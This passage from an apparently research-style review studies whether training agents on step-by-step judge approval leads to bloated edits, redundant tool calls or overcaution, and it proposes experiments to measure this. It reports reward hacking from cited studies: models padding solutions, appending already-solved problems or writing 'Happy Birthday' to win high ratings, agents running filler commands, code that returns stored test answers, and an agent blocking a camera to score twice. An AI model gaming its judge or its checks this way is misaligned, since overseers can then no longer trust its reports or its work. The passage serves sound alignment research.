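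The paper's training results are better evidence of waste than its labels are. CARE-PO trains an agent with a reward that falls as the agent exceeds a call budget set for each task. On GAIA, in the setting that used the fewest calls, the 9-billion-parameter model went from 8.3 calls per question to 3.4, and its success rate barely changed, from 40.2% to 39.8%. The 27-billion-parameter model halved its calls, and its success rate rose from 51% to 57%. Success should have fallen if most of the eliminated calls had been useful.

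However, the judge considered 21% of the calls that the smaller model gave up necessary, and that model's success rate fell on four sets of simpler questions. More than half of its saving came from runs that had previously reached the 20-call limit, and nearly all of those runs had ended in a wrong answer. The waste was concentrated in runs that were going badly, so the 68% is a poor guide to how much an agent wastes when it is close to finishing. These results all come from question answering, and repeated test runs in coding may follow a different pattern.

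### What larger patches cost

Even a useful extra has to be worth the time it takes to review. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites advice to read no more than 200 lines of code an hour, and research in which reviewers of large diffs found fewer defects. It also links large diffs to less useful comments and longer delays. At 200 lines an hour, a 17-line fix takes about five minutes to review, and one 2.33 times as long takes about 12. The extra seven minutes are worthwhile for a test that catches a serious bug, but they add up over hundreds of patches whose extra tests catch nothing new.

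Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company, each of whom answered only some of the questions. Of those asked, 47% said that the changes they reviewed were too large at least half the time. Since colleagues began writing code with AI, 60% had seen this more often and 13% less often. Many also said that they now reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. One developer described additions that authors often said they hadn't intended when asked about them, and called these a maintenance burden. These are impressions from one company, and *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that studies disagree on whether AI-written pull requests are larger at all, though it treats it as established that larger pull requests meet more friction and are less likely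 to be merged.

Records of actual reviews are consistent with this. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of about 0.6 between the size of a pull request and the number of reviews and comments, across 33,707 pull requests written by agents. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human code. Neither figure isolates the effect of padding, because a difficult task needs both a larger patch and more discussion.

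The same problem affects comparisons of pull requests with and without tests. In *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?*, Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026) found that GitHub Copilot's pull requests with tests had a median of 323 changed lines and took 24 hours to close. Those without tests had 49 lines and took 5.5 hours. Projects merged 57% of the pull requests with tests and 54% of those without. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), projects merged 62% of agents' code changes with tests and 77% of those without. That study's figures combine several agents, and the changes with tests may have been more ambitious, so the gap doesn't show that reviewers dislike tests.

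In a study by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks without being told who wrote them. Maintainers are the people who decide what goes into a project. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. This estimate is adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of a sample of human patches that their projects had already merged.

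Bloat explains only part of those rejections. Some patches didn't fix the problem properly or broke other code, and the category for poor code quality combined wordy code with violations of the project's style. METR also told the maintainers to ignore the projects' requirements for tests, so the study doesn't show how the maintainers would have judged added tests. The agents had no chance to respond to comments, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The result is a good reason for a judge to look beyond test results, but it doesn't show that the judge should simply prefer smaller patches.

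### Which extras deserve credit

A judge has the strongest reason to credit tests that catch faults the existing tests miss. It can also fairly credit code that handles a situation the task implies but the tests omit, since over a third of the apparently unneeded blocks did this. In both cases, the credit should depend on what the extra code does. In the web shop example, the four new tests that don't cover the empty order list would earn credit only if they caught faults the other tests miss.

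Unrequested behaviour should lower the rating unless it has a specific justification, such as preventing a likely failure, because someone has to review it and it may do harm. Documentation made up 13% of the extra edits on bug fixes, but it is harder to judge because Goel and colleagues did not measure whether anyone found it useful, and its usefulness probably varies by project.

For tool calls, a judge should credit a check based on what the agent knew before running it, even if the check finds nothing. In the web shop, the second agent's first test run would earn credit, but the two repeats would not.

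## Does training on step approval make agents do more than needed?

In theory, training on step approval can make agents do more than needed. If a judge slightly overrates an extra check, an agent trained on its ratings may run two or three times as many checks. In several experiments, models trained partly on step ratings learned to run filler commands, repeat searches and split simple sums into many steps. But those experiments combined the ratings of many steps or mixed them with an outcome reward, so they don't isolate the effect of step approval.

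### How a small bias changes one decision

Suppose the web shop agent has fixed the bug and run the tests once. It can now submit the fix or check again. The judge rates submitting 0.80. Checking again deserves 0.78, but the judge overrates checks by 0.05 and gives it 0.83. (These numbers are invented.)

Training usually rewards high ratings but penalises the agent for moving far from the starting model. It looks for the policy, meaning the agent's probabilities of choosing each action, that maximises

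average rating − β × distance from the starting policy.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and β sets how heavily it counts. For a single decision, the best policy is

probability of an action ∝ starting probability × exp(rating / β).

If the agent was equally likely to check or submit before training, its odds of checking after training are exp((rating of checking − rating of submitting) / β). With β = 0.05, those odds are exp(−0.4), or 0.67, under a fair judge and exp(0.6), or 1.82, under the biased judge.

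An agent that checks again with probability p at every decision runs an average of p / (1 − p) extra checks before it submits, which equals the odds of checking again. The bias therefore raises the average from 0.67 extra checks to 1.82. It raises the chance of five or more extra checks proportionally more, from 1% to 11%.

The same bias does more harm when β is small, because the agent then follows the ratings more closely:

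| β | Extra checks with the fair judge | Extra checks with the biased judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.16 |
| 0.05 | 0.67 | 1.82 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 20.1 |
| 0 (fully greedy) | 0 | The agent never submits |

Stronger training improves the agent if the judge is fair and makes it worse if the judge is biased. The average number of checks is also proportional to the agent's starting odds of checking rather than submitting. If the agent submitted nine times as often as it checked before training, then at β = 0.05 it would average only 0.07 checks with a fair judge and 0.20 with a biased one, though the bias would still nearly triple the number of checks.

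All of this assumes that the tenth check gets the same 0.83 rating as the first. A judge that sees the earlier checks may rate later ones lower. If the rating fell by 0.04 with each repeat, from 0.83 to 0.79 to 0.75 and so on, the average at β = 0.05 would be about 1.03 extra checks, and the greedy agent would check once and then submit. Whether ratings fall like this probably matters more than the exact size of the bonus.

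### What one-step training removes

Adding up step ratings rewards extra checks even when the judge rates each check below stopping, as the earlier example of repeated test runs showed. With a fair judge here, the ratings total 0.80 if the agent submits at once and 8.60 if it checks ten times first. Discounting later ratings barely helps, because checking first still scores higher as long as a rating one step later counts for more than 2.5% of its value.

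Step approval removes this motive because the agent compares only 0.78 with 0.80, so a greedy agent submits. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence the current rating but not later ones.

The agent can still learn to postpone finishing. The biased judge scores another check at 0.83 and finishing at 0.80, so the agent checks again. It then faces the same comparison, makes the same choice, and ends up running a long series of checks without ever planning one.

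It can also learn to make each step larger, because one rating covers a whole edit. Suppose that before training, the agent adds four lines of padding to an edit on average, with an 80% chance of adding another line after each one. If the judge's rating rises by 0.005 per line of padding, the formula with β = 0.05 gives an average of 7.6 lines after training. If it rises by 0.01, the average is about 43. Above roughly 0.011, the formula gives no finite average, and the edit grows until the bonus levels off or the agent runs out of space.

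Changing the step size doesn't remove both problems. The agent can pad a step that contains a whole edit with its tests, while making each test a separate step gives the agent another chance to postpone finishing after every test. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that letting the agent explain an action before the judge rates it can make single-step reward hacking more likely. An agent could then learn to describe a pointless test run as a sensible precaution.

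### Adding, averaging or taking the lowest rating

Most systems that train on step ratings combine them into a score for the whole trajectory, and the method they choose affects how much padding pays. Suppose a judge rates each step as good (1) or bad (0), and three of an agent's five steps are good. The agent could add five trivial steps that the judge also rates as good, or it could leave out the two bad ones:

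| How the ratings are combined | Original five steps | With five trivial good steps added | With the two bad steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Lowest rating | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the reward is the sum of the step ratings, every step with a positive rating increases it. An average increases only if a new step is rated above it, so padding is most useful to an agent that is doing badly, because the extra steps dilute its mistakes. If an agent's first five steps were all rated 1, five more with the same rating would leave the average at 1.

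Scoring a run by its lowest step rating gives no reward for extra good steps. But it can lead the agent to do less than needed, because every step is another chance of a low rating. If the judge sometimes mistakenly gives useful checks low ratings, the agent may learn to skip them.

### Longer and shorter solutions in mathematics

The needless sub-steps that models learned in *ScalePRM* show what averaging can do in practice. The reward for a mathematics solution was

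0.4 × share of steps judged correct + 0.6 × verdict on the whole solution,

and the same model made both judgments. As training went on, both the reward and the number of steps rose steadily. The model solved one problem in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later. Of the four reward formulas in the comparison, this one led to the lowest test accuracy.

The training algorithm, GRPO, may explain why agents add unnecessary steps for so little reward. Adding five trivial good steps, as in the table, raises the reward by only 0.08, while changing the verdict from wrong to right raises it by 0.6. But GRPO compares several attempts at the same problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides by how much the rewards vary. When all the attempts get the same verdict, only the step scores distinguish them, and the division makes small differences count as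 much as large ones.

Another formula in *ScalePRM* used a step's rating only if it agreed with the verdict. Without a penalty on the number of steps, solutions grew even more. The judge had trouble with long solutions and marked few of their steps as wrong, so length itself raised the ratings. Gemini 2.0 Flash similarly accepted more wrong programs after researchers added unused functions.

The models also learned a cruder kind of padding when the reward was only the judge's verdict, with no format rules. After attempting the problem, they appended an unrelated problem that they had already solved. The judge graded the appended problem instead and gave full marks, while accuracy on real tests fell to almost zero.

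Dividing each step's reward by the number of steps had the opposite effect and shrank solutions to a single step. To see why, suppose one solution has a single correct step worth 1, and another has ten correct steps worth 0.1 each, so both total 1. The average over all 11 steps is 2/11, or about 0.18. The single step is 0.82 above that average, while each of the ten steps is 0.082 below it, for a total of 0.82 below. Training therefore favours the one-step solution even though both are entirely correct.

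*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports the same fault in a different formula. The formula subtracted the average step reward of competing solutions from every step, so a solution with more steps lost more in total. The model learned to put everything into one very long step, so the number of steps no longer indicated how much it wrote.

The main experiment used a process reward model trained on human labels, and compared summing the ratings with a formula based on the lowest rating. With sums, training collapsed by step 25. By step 80, the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30, from 39.5 before training. With the lowest-rating formula, the best version of the model reached 49.3.

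The model trained on summed ratings had learned to plan without solving. In one solution that Cheng and colleagues print with its ratings, the first three steps only plan and are rated from 0.75 to 0.99, while four of the six solving steps have negative ratings. Adding later ratings to each step's value made the planning steps more likely and all the solving steps less likely. Even a solving step rated 0.90 became less likely, because mistakes followed it.

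Using the lowest rating only delayed the problem. Around step 270, the model trained without known answers began to write irrelevant replies such as "Happy Birthday", or nothing, and the reward model rated these highly. The reward model processes text from left to right, so its ratings couldn't take into account that no solution would follow. Training with known answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this in the main experiment.

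Both projects used a weak penalty for moving away from the starting model, with a coefficient of 0.001. The coefficient is not directly comparable with the β in the web shop example, because both projects also transformed or rescaled their rewards, but it suggests that their models could follow the ratings closely. Their results are evidence against combining step ratings, but weaker evidence against step approval, which would not have credited a planning step with the ratings of later steps.

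### Filler commands in coding agents

The closest result for coding agents comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained a 9-billion-parameter model with their Lean4AgenticRL system. A judge in the system helps decide whether the agent has completed each stage of its work, such as reproducing the bug.

The researchers trained the model again without the system's penalty for repeated and do-nothing commands to test whether the penalty mattered. The agent learned to satisfy the judge with filler, printing fixed messages and repeating commands that only read files. It ran 18.7% more tool calls than the agent trained with the penalty, and solved 49.4% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified instead of 56.0%. Repeated commands rose by 66.8% compared with the untrained model, while the agent trained with the penalty produced almost none.

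The judge had limited influence on the reward. A working solution was worth 1 and a failed one −1. The stage rating added or subtracted 0.5 if the solution worked and 0.2 if it failed. The system used stage ratings only for problems where all attempts had failed or at least 75% had succeeded. But when all attempts at a problem fail, they all get the same outcome score, so the stage ratings determine which behaviour training reinforces. The agent could then earn a higher reward by convincing the judge that it had completed a stage, even if it was no closer to fixing the bug.

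This happened even though the judge was rarely wrong. The researchers had a stronger model recheck 5,912 stage ratings from the system's training data, and it disagreed with 4.8% of them, most often because the judge had seen only part of a long stage. Training makes the steps a judge gets wrong more common, so even a judge that is right about most steps can be easy to exploit.

This is good evidence that agents can learn from a judge's ratings to run useless commands, but the experiment kept the judge and removed the penalty. Wang and colleagues also trained a model on outcomes alone, but the published comparison covers tasks solved, not tool calls. Outcome rewards can increase tool use too, so some of the extra calls might have appeared without a judge. The judge also rated whole stages, and repeating a command could make a stage look more thorough. Under step approval, each repeat would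 need its own high rating.

### Repeated searches in visual agents

In *Making Every Tool Call Count*, Long, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to answer questions about images. The agent could crop the image, search for similar images or search for text. For each training question, a stronger model had listed the evidence needed. A judge decided whether each tool call was aimed at a piece of evidence on that list, and whether the agent took the right information from the result. The full reward also penalized the agent for seeking the same piece of evidence again.

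One version kept the reward for correct answers, but its step reward depended only on what each call was aimed at. It no longer mattered whether the agent used the result or repeated itself:

| Reward | Tool calls per question | Accuracy on search questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers and the aim of each call | 5.36 | 34.6% |
| Correct answers only | 3.11 | 58.0% |
| Full reward | 1.55 | 59.4% |

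The agent rewarded for aims made more than three times as many calls as the one with the full reward. After about 100 training steps, its step reward rose sharply while its reward for correct answers collapsed. In one example, it had to find when the game *Stray* came out on Nintendo Switch. Its first search returned the date, but it ran eight more searches, mostly for the same information, before giving the right answer.

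The judge may have been right about every one of those searches, because each targeted something the question required. But the rating was flawed because it ignored information the agent already had.

The comparison doesn't show which component mattered more, because this version of the reward dropped two at once. The run on correct answers alone also used about half as many training questions. The step reward reached about 1.6, although the published formula credits each piece of evidence only once and can't exceed 1. The run must have used a different formula or scale, and if it rewarded repeated calls, the extra searches are less surprising.

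A second comparison removed only the penalty for repetition. Long and colleagues had a judge label the calls in 300 trajectories from each model. Before training, the model made 2.16 calls per trajectory, and 4.9% of them were redundant. After training without the penalty, it made 2.35 calls per trajectory, and 13.5% were redundant, so redundant calls rose from about 0.11 to 0.32 per trajectory. With the penalty, only 1% of calls were redundant. A judge that checked whether the agent used the results was therefore not enough to prevent repetition.

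Long and colleagues also trained on whole trajectories, crediting each call with the total reward instead of its own rating. This gives the agent more reason to collect ratings than step approval would.

### MONA's experiments

Farquhar and colleagues trained agents on step approval, but their language-model experiments gave the agents little chance to do more than needed. In the test-writing experiment, the agent took two steps: it wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The instructions asked for ten tests, and the agent lost a little reward for writing any other number or for writing long code. A judge's bias towards size would therefore have had little effect. The agent also had no third step in which to run its tests again.

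Over ten training runs per method, ordinary reinforcement learning produced the trivially easy tests described earlier, and code that did poorly on better tests. The MONA agents earned less reward in training but wrote better code. Their judge's ratings didn't account for how much of the problem the tests covered, so step approval can work with an incomplete rating. This may not hold when the judge rewards something useless.

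MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of code that recognises each expected test and returns the stored answer. Such code grows with every test, so this hack would also make an edit longer.

In another experiment, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole. Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval and found that the short-sighted agent then did the right thing less consistently. With large errors, it needed to look further ahead to do well. A bias towards size differs from these random errors because it favours the same kind of action every time. The agent also received a penalty of 0.01 for each move that didn't score, which discouraged it from wasting time.

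### Overcaution

Overcaution is a learned tendency to check, ask or wait when finishing would be better. The derivation for the extra check also applies here, so if the judge gives 0.83 to asking the shop's owner for confirmation and 0.80 to submitting the fix, the trained agent will ask more often than it submits. Overcaution can make patches smaller, because an agent that keeps asking may never write one, so measuring only patch size could make overcaution look like an improvement.

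Even an unbiased judge can make an agent overcautious if it rates whether a step is correct instead of how much it helps. A plan is easier to get right than a calculation. In the solution that Cheng and colleagues print, planning always got a high rating and solving often got a negative one. With ratings like those, even an agent trained one step at a time could learn to keep planning. MONA's approval is supposed to measure progress, and a judge that measured progress well would give a fourth planning step a low rating because it adds little.

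Approval can also pass the judge's own habits on to the agent. In the most cautious version that Farquhar and colleagues describe, the overseer imagines completing the task and approves actions that would help. If the overseer would run the tests three times, it has a reason to approve the third run.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) describes the only experiment here that replaces MONA's ideal approval with a learned one. It uses the same box-pushing task on a four-by-four grid. The agent can cheat by blocking a camera with one box, which lets it score twice. Heath trained one classifier to predict whether a move would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to cheating. The approval was the difference between the two predictions.

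| Training | Intended behaviour | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 91.5% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 99.9% | 0% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 11.9% | 0% |

With learned approval, the agent neither cheated nor did the task in about 88% of cases. Heath thinks this was because the agent was undertrained, not because it was overcautious. The learned-approval runs lasted 768 to 3,072 training steps, versus about a million in the original work, and most settings had only one run. Heath also suggests that the classifiers may have been too inaccurate for the agent to learn anything from them.

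The measurements can't separate these explanations. They sort episodes into intended behaviour, cheating and failure, so an agent that hesitates beside the hole and one that wanders at random both count as failures. If the trained agent brought the box close to the hole more often than an untrained agent but still didn't push it in, that would suggest reluctance. The grid also has no equivalent of a longer test or a larger edit, so the experiment can't test for a bias towards size.

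### An experiment with a known bias

None of these six studies measured a judge's bias towards size and then trained an agent on that judge's step approval. A direct experiment could use a coding agent, a set of bug fixes with hidden tests, and test suites that always give the same result on the same code. The judge would rate each proposed step without seeing what happened later.

The researchers would first measure the judge's bias on the starting agent's own work, using padded and unpadded copies of the same edits and test runs that are useful in one history and redundant in another. They would then train copies of the agent with different rewards:

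- the final outcome only
- the judge's step ratings, unchanged
- the step ratings with the measured bias subtracted
- the corrected ratings plus a known bonus for redundant checks
- the unchanged ratings added up over the whole trajectory

The known bonus is the most important part, because it shows how much a bias of a given size changes behaviour. It should take several values, since the formula predicts that its effect grows quickly. For the invented ratings in the web shop, with β = 0.05, the predictions are:

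| Bonus for another check | Expected extra checks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.02 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 1.82 |
| 0.10 | 4.95 |

A second set of runs could instead give a bonus for each added line of code. Subtracting the measured bias from the ratings would show whether the judge's natural bias matters. Adding up the unchanged ratings would show how much worse the results become when the agent can also collect ratings.

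To distinguish unnecessary work from failure, the researchers would save the code after every step and later run the hidden tests on each version, without showing the judge the results. They could then count the steps the agent took after its code first passed. They would classify an agent as overcautious if it had a working fix but never submitted it, and as failed if it never had one. For edits, they would record the number of changed lines, the necessity precision, and how many deliberately inserted bugs the new tests caught. The last measure would keep them from mistaking useful tests for wasted work.

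Each reward would need several training runs, since a single run can go wrong by chance. MONA's language-model experiments used five or ten runs per method. The step limit should be high, and the researchers should report how often agents reached it, because a low limit would hide an agent that never submits.

Finally, researchers would measure the judge's bias again on the trained agents' work. A judge that was almost neutral about the starting agent's edits may be much more biased toward the kinds of padding that agents learn during training. If so, testing the judge before training would underestimate how much excess work it later causes.

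## Other causes of bloated edits and excessive tool use

Agents also make bloated edits and unnecessary tool calls when no judge has rated them. In one experiment, a model rewarded only for correct answers tripled its use of tools. Prompts that urge thoroughness and users who keep asking for more can have similar effects. A bloated edit or redundant check alone is therefore not evidence of a biased judge.

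### Rewards for correct answers only

Zeng and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter as the only tool. The models learned first from worked examples and then through reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended only on the final answer. Each attempt could include up to 16 turns with a tool call. On competition problems used for validation, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 to 6.8 such turns per problem.

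No judge rated these calls. Some of the models' habits may come from earlier preference training, but that training ended before the increase began.

Zeng and colleagues set a ceiling on reasonable tool calls by measuring each model just before reinforcement learning. The ceiling, called tool@1024, is the maximum number of calls needed to reach a correct answer, averaged across problems. A problem seems to count as four if the model's successful attempts at it used one, two and four calls. After reinforcement learning, the models consistently exceeded this apparently generous limit.

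Calls above the ceiling weren't necessarily wasted, though. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 10% of the 2024 competition problems before training and 40% after. Problems it never solved before training can't contribute successful attempts to the ceiling, and they may well need more calls than the easier ones.

A second round of training, in which a correct answer lost 0.05 points for each tool call, gives better evidence of waste. Across three benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model's calls fell from 5.1 to 1.7 per problem, while its accuracy fell only from 51.9% to 50.8%. The 32-billion-parameter model's calls fell from 2.8 to 1.1, and its accuracy rose slightly.

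The penalty was small. A correct answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so for a model with an even chance of success, a first call was worthwhile if it raised that chance by more than about 1.3 percentage points. Most of the calls that disappeared probably added less than that. But some may have been useful, since the smaller model's accuracy on the 2024 competition problems fell from 40.0% to 35.8%.

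Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Anti-Length Shift* that reasoning models trained on checkable answers also often write far too much text in response to simple questions.

### Misjudging what the model already knows

Zeng and colleagues' second explanation is that models underestimate their own knowledge. To test this, they had each model answer every question 1,024 times without tools and measured its knowledge by the share of correct answers. They then gave it the tools. A model that estimated its knowledge accurately would make fewer tool calls on questions it nearly always answers correctly without tools.

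Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 tool calls on questions that it answered correctly more than 90% of the time without tools, and it often made no calls on questions it almost never got right. Using tools even lowered its accuracy on the questions it answered most reliably without them.

The researchers tried to correct each cause separately. To address misjudged knowledge, they showed the model pairs of correct attempts at the same question and trained it to prefer the one with fewer tool calls. This cut the calls of ReTool-32B, a model trained to use tools, by 82.8% and raised its accuracy by about 3 points. Qwen3-8B's calls fell by 22.7%. To address the reward, they used the penalty of 0.05 per call.

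These experiments don't fully separate the causes. Training a model to prefer attempts with fewer calls also penalizes calls, so it could reduce them even if the model's estimate of its own knowledge stayed the same. ReTool-32B had also already been trained on outcome rewards, which could have caused the excess calls that the preference training removed.

The timing is stronger evidence that the reward is a cause. A misjudgment present from the start can explain why a model makes 2.2 calls, but not the rise to 6.8 during training, although training may have made the misjudgment worse. All of these experiments used a Python interpreter for mathematics, so the balance between the two causes may differ for an agent that searches a codebase or runs tests.

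### Agents asked to refactor again and again

The user's request can also produce unnecessary edits. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to refactor code that was already in good shape, which means reorganising it without changing what it does. The code was 50 short Java programs that solve textbook problems and ten highly graded student projects. A language model played the user and asked for more refactoring in each of ten turns. It was told never to say what to change or why.

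The agents were Codex with three GPT models and Claude Code with two Claude models. They left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns. On the short programs, Claude Opus 4.8 first left the code unchanged after about three turns on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 after about five, while the GPT models usually kept editing until close to the end.

The researchers counted the lines each agent added, deleted or modified before its first turn without an edit, and divided the total by the length of the original program. On the short programs, this ratio ranged from 8.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 never stopped before the tenth turn on these programs, so its figure covers the entire session. On the student projects, which had between 1,395 and 2,065 lines, the ratio ranged from 0.47 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.88 for GPT-5.4.

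Jiang and colleagues attribute the editing to over-compliance, meaning that the agent edits to satisfy the user even when the code doesn't need it. They trace this tendency to training that rewards whatever a rater approves of. If they are right, the cause is still a kind of judge, namely the reward model used in preference training. But the experiment didn't compare models with different training, so it can't test whether training causes the over-compliance.

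A simpler explanation is that the agents did what the user asked. Someone who asks for refactoring ten times in a row seems to want changes, and nothing in the request suggests that leaving the code alone would be acceptable. Jiang and colleagues call their simulated user "semi-adversarial" and a worst case.

Some of their results support over-compliance as an explanation. Standard measures of code quality improved sharply after the first turn and then hardly changed, while the classes became more dependent on one another. By these measures, the first round of edits was often worthwhile but most later ones weren't. The researchers didn't check whether the programs still worked.

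The agents also sometimes said that the code needed no more changes and edited it anyway. On the student projects, Claude Opus 4.8 did this in 71.7% of the turns in which it seemed to say so. Across the study, the agents did it in about 170 of about 600 such turns. However, a keyword search identified these turns, so an agent that makes one small improvement and then says the rest is fine would count as contradicting itself.

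Jiang and colleagues also varied the user's wording. When the request was just the word "refactor", the agents were often unsure what the user wanted, and some recognised that they were being tested. When the simulated user was an expert who gave specific directions, the agents changed even more code. The researchers take this as evidence that over-compliance doesn't depend on the wording. But an agent is supposed to carry out specific instructions, and that simpler explanation fits the evidence at least as well.

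The request probably explains most of the editing, but not why the programs grew. Refactoring can make code shorter as well as longer, yet every model added far more classes and methods than it removed. On the short programs, Claude Opus 4.8 added an average of 42 and deleted 7. GPT-5.4 also removed an average of 13 elements that it had added in earlier turns. A habit of adding code could come from a judge, human raters or the code the model learned from, but the study can't show which.

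It is also unclear how much of this happens in ordinary work, where people rarely make the same request ten times. *Agentic Refactoring* (2025) found that small, local changes such as renaming a variable made up 27.6% of agents' refactorings and 24.4% of people's. By that measure, agents' everyday refactoring is not very different from people's.

Having the user say in every turn that leaving the code unchanged is a perfectly good answer would help decide between the explanations. If the agents then stopped after one round of edits, the original wording was responsible. If they continued, over-compliance or a habit of editing would be more likely.

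### Training can also discourage useful calls

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes one way an outcome reward can push an agent to make fewer tool calls, even when the calls are useful.

The paper studies a version of GRPO in which the final answer determines the credit for everything the model wrote in an attempt. A correct answer makes all of that text, including the tool calls, more likely in future, and a wrong answer makes it less likely. A successful tool call therefore gets negative credit if a later mistake makes the final answer wrong.

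The method also averages over tokens, so an attempt with four times as many tokens has four times as much influence. Suppose a model makes two attempts at a problem, with these invented and simplified numbers:

| Attempt | Tokens | Tokens in tool calls | Credit for each token | Tool credit per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 40 | +1 | +0.40 |
| Wrong | 400 | 120 | −1 | −0.30 |

The last column is the credit multiplied by the share of the attempt's tokens that are in tool calls. If both attempts count equally, the average tool credit is +0.05, and training makes tool calls slightly more likely. If every token counts equally, the same attempts and results give an average of (40 − 120) / 500 = −0.16, and training makes tool calls less likely.

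The general rule is

credit weighted by length − credit weighted equally = covariance of length and tool credit / average length.

Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. Here it is negative because the longer attempt has the lower tool credit. This is common in practice because failed calls lead to more calls. In the paper's main experiment, which trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, the trained model called a tool again in the next turn after 89% of failed first calls, but after only 12% of successful ones. Attempts that go badly therefore tend to be long, and length weighting gives them more influence.

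The effect was large in that experiment. In 368 of 500 training batches (73.6%), the overall tool credit was positive when all attempts counted equally and negative when they were weighted by length. The reverse happened in only five batches. The researchers calculated both versions from the same batches in a single training run. They didn't train a second model with equal weighting to see whether it would use tools differently.

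The model in this run also kept using tools, in 68% of attempts during the first 200 training steps and 72% afterwards, but the quality of its calls declined. The share that ran successfully fell from 69% to 48%, and the average number of calls in wrong attempts rose from 1.1 to 2.0. Negative credit may have made the model worse at writing working calls without making it less inclined to try. In another experiment, however, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with a method called ReTool drifted towards answering without tools.

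There is some evidence that correcting the credit helps. The researchers raised the credit of tool calls whenever its average was negative, and made two other changes to the training. The 1.5-billion-parameter model then averaged 33.2% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 28.6% under the usual method. With only the other two changes, it averaged 30.3%.

These results seem to conflict with those of Zeng and colleagues, whose models made more tool calls as training went on. The team also followed ReTool and used an algorithm that gave longer attempts more weight. One possible reason for the difference is that their models had first learned from worked examples and so made fewer failed calls. Whether tool calls get positive or negative credit depends on whether wrong attempts contain more tool-call text per turn than correct ones, and a model that rarely has to retry might not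 show that pattern. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

An agent trained on outcomes is not a neutral standard for measuring a judge's bias. If it makes fewer tool calls than an agent trained on the judge's ratings, the ratings may have trained the second agent to make unnecessary calls, or the outcome reward may have trained the first to skip useful ones.

### What developers say about their own models

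Companies that build coding models acknowledge that some models do too much, but rarely say why. The coding-agent company Cognition is an exception. In *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, Baronio, Pan and colleagues (2026) write that large-scale reinforcement learning introduced undesirable behaviours, including "excessive self-verification" and a high number of turns.

The same model had stopped writing the unnecessary unit tests and documentation that its predecessor wrote. Both started from the same pre-trained model, so the differences must come from later training. Training therefore seems able to reduce padding in edits while increasing unnecessary checking, which suggests that the two don't always share a cause. But Baronio and colleagues don't describe the reward, so a judge could have contributed to either change.

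The extra checking also appears to have been avoidable. According to TAAFT's *SWE 1.6*, an entry in a directory of AI tools, the version released in April 2026 performed about as well on benchmarks as the preview while overthinking and looping less.

Anthropic mostly offers remedies for bloated edits and excessive tool use. Its *Anti-Overengineering Prompt*, written for Claude Opus 4.5, tells the model not to clean up the code around a bug fix or handle errors that can't occur. The company's *Prompting best practices* warns that Claude Opus 4.6 may gather a lot of context without being asked, and lists "over-verification" as a topic in its guidance for Claude Opus 5. It also advises developers to remove instructions such as "If in doubt, use [tool]", because they make newer models call tools too often.

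Prompts can also cause excessive tool use. PromptHub, a site about writing prompts, reports that Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had an older prompt that pressed the model to be thorough. The prompt had worked well with earlier models, but it led GPT-5 to repeat searches and make too many tool calls. After Cursor softened the wording, GPT-5 made better decisions. This account is second-hand and gives no figures, but it is useful because the model stayed the same when the prompt changed. The prompt triggered the extra searches, although training explains why GPT-5 responded to it so strongly.

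Instructions can hide a model's tendency to bloat its edits as well as cause it. Claude Code's built-in instructions used to tell the model to write no comments by default and to create planning documents only if the user asked. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) explains that older models needed such rules because many of their comments would otherwise have been incorrect. For newer models, Anthropic removed more than 80% of the instructions with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations, but it doesn't say whether those evaluations measured unnecessary code or comments.

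Comparing agents from the outside therefore shows the combined effect of training and instructions. For example, the models that left more unneeded code in bug fixes than developers did may have had a different reward, different initial behavior or both.

### An experiment to apportion the blame

Researchers could measure how much the judge contributes to bloated edits and excessive tool use by reusing three of the rewards from the experiment with a known bias: the outcome only, the biased judge's ratings, and the corrected ratings.

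They should train with each judge twice, starting once from the original agent and once from the agent already trained on outcomes. Under the formula used earlier for the extra check, training multiplies the average number of checks by a factor. The same bias therefore adds more checks to an agent that already makes many. These invented averages of redundant checks per task show why that matters:

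| Training with a judge | Original agent | Agent already trained on outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Corrected judge | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Biased judge | 0.80 | 2.00 |

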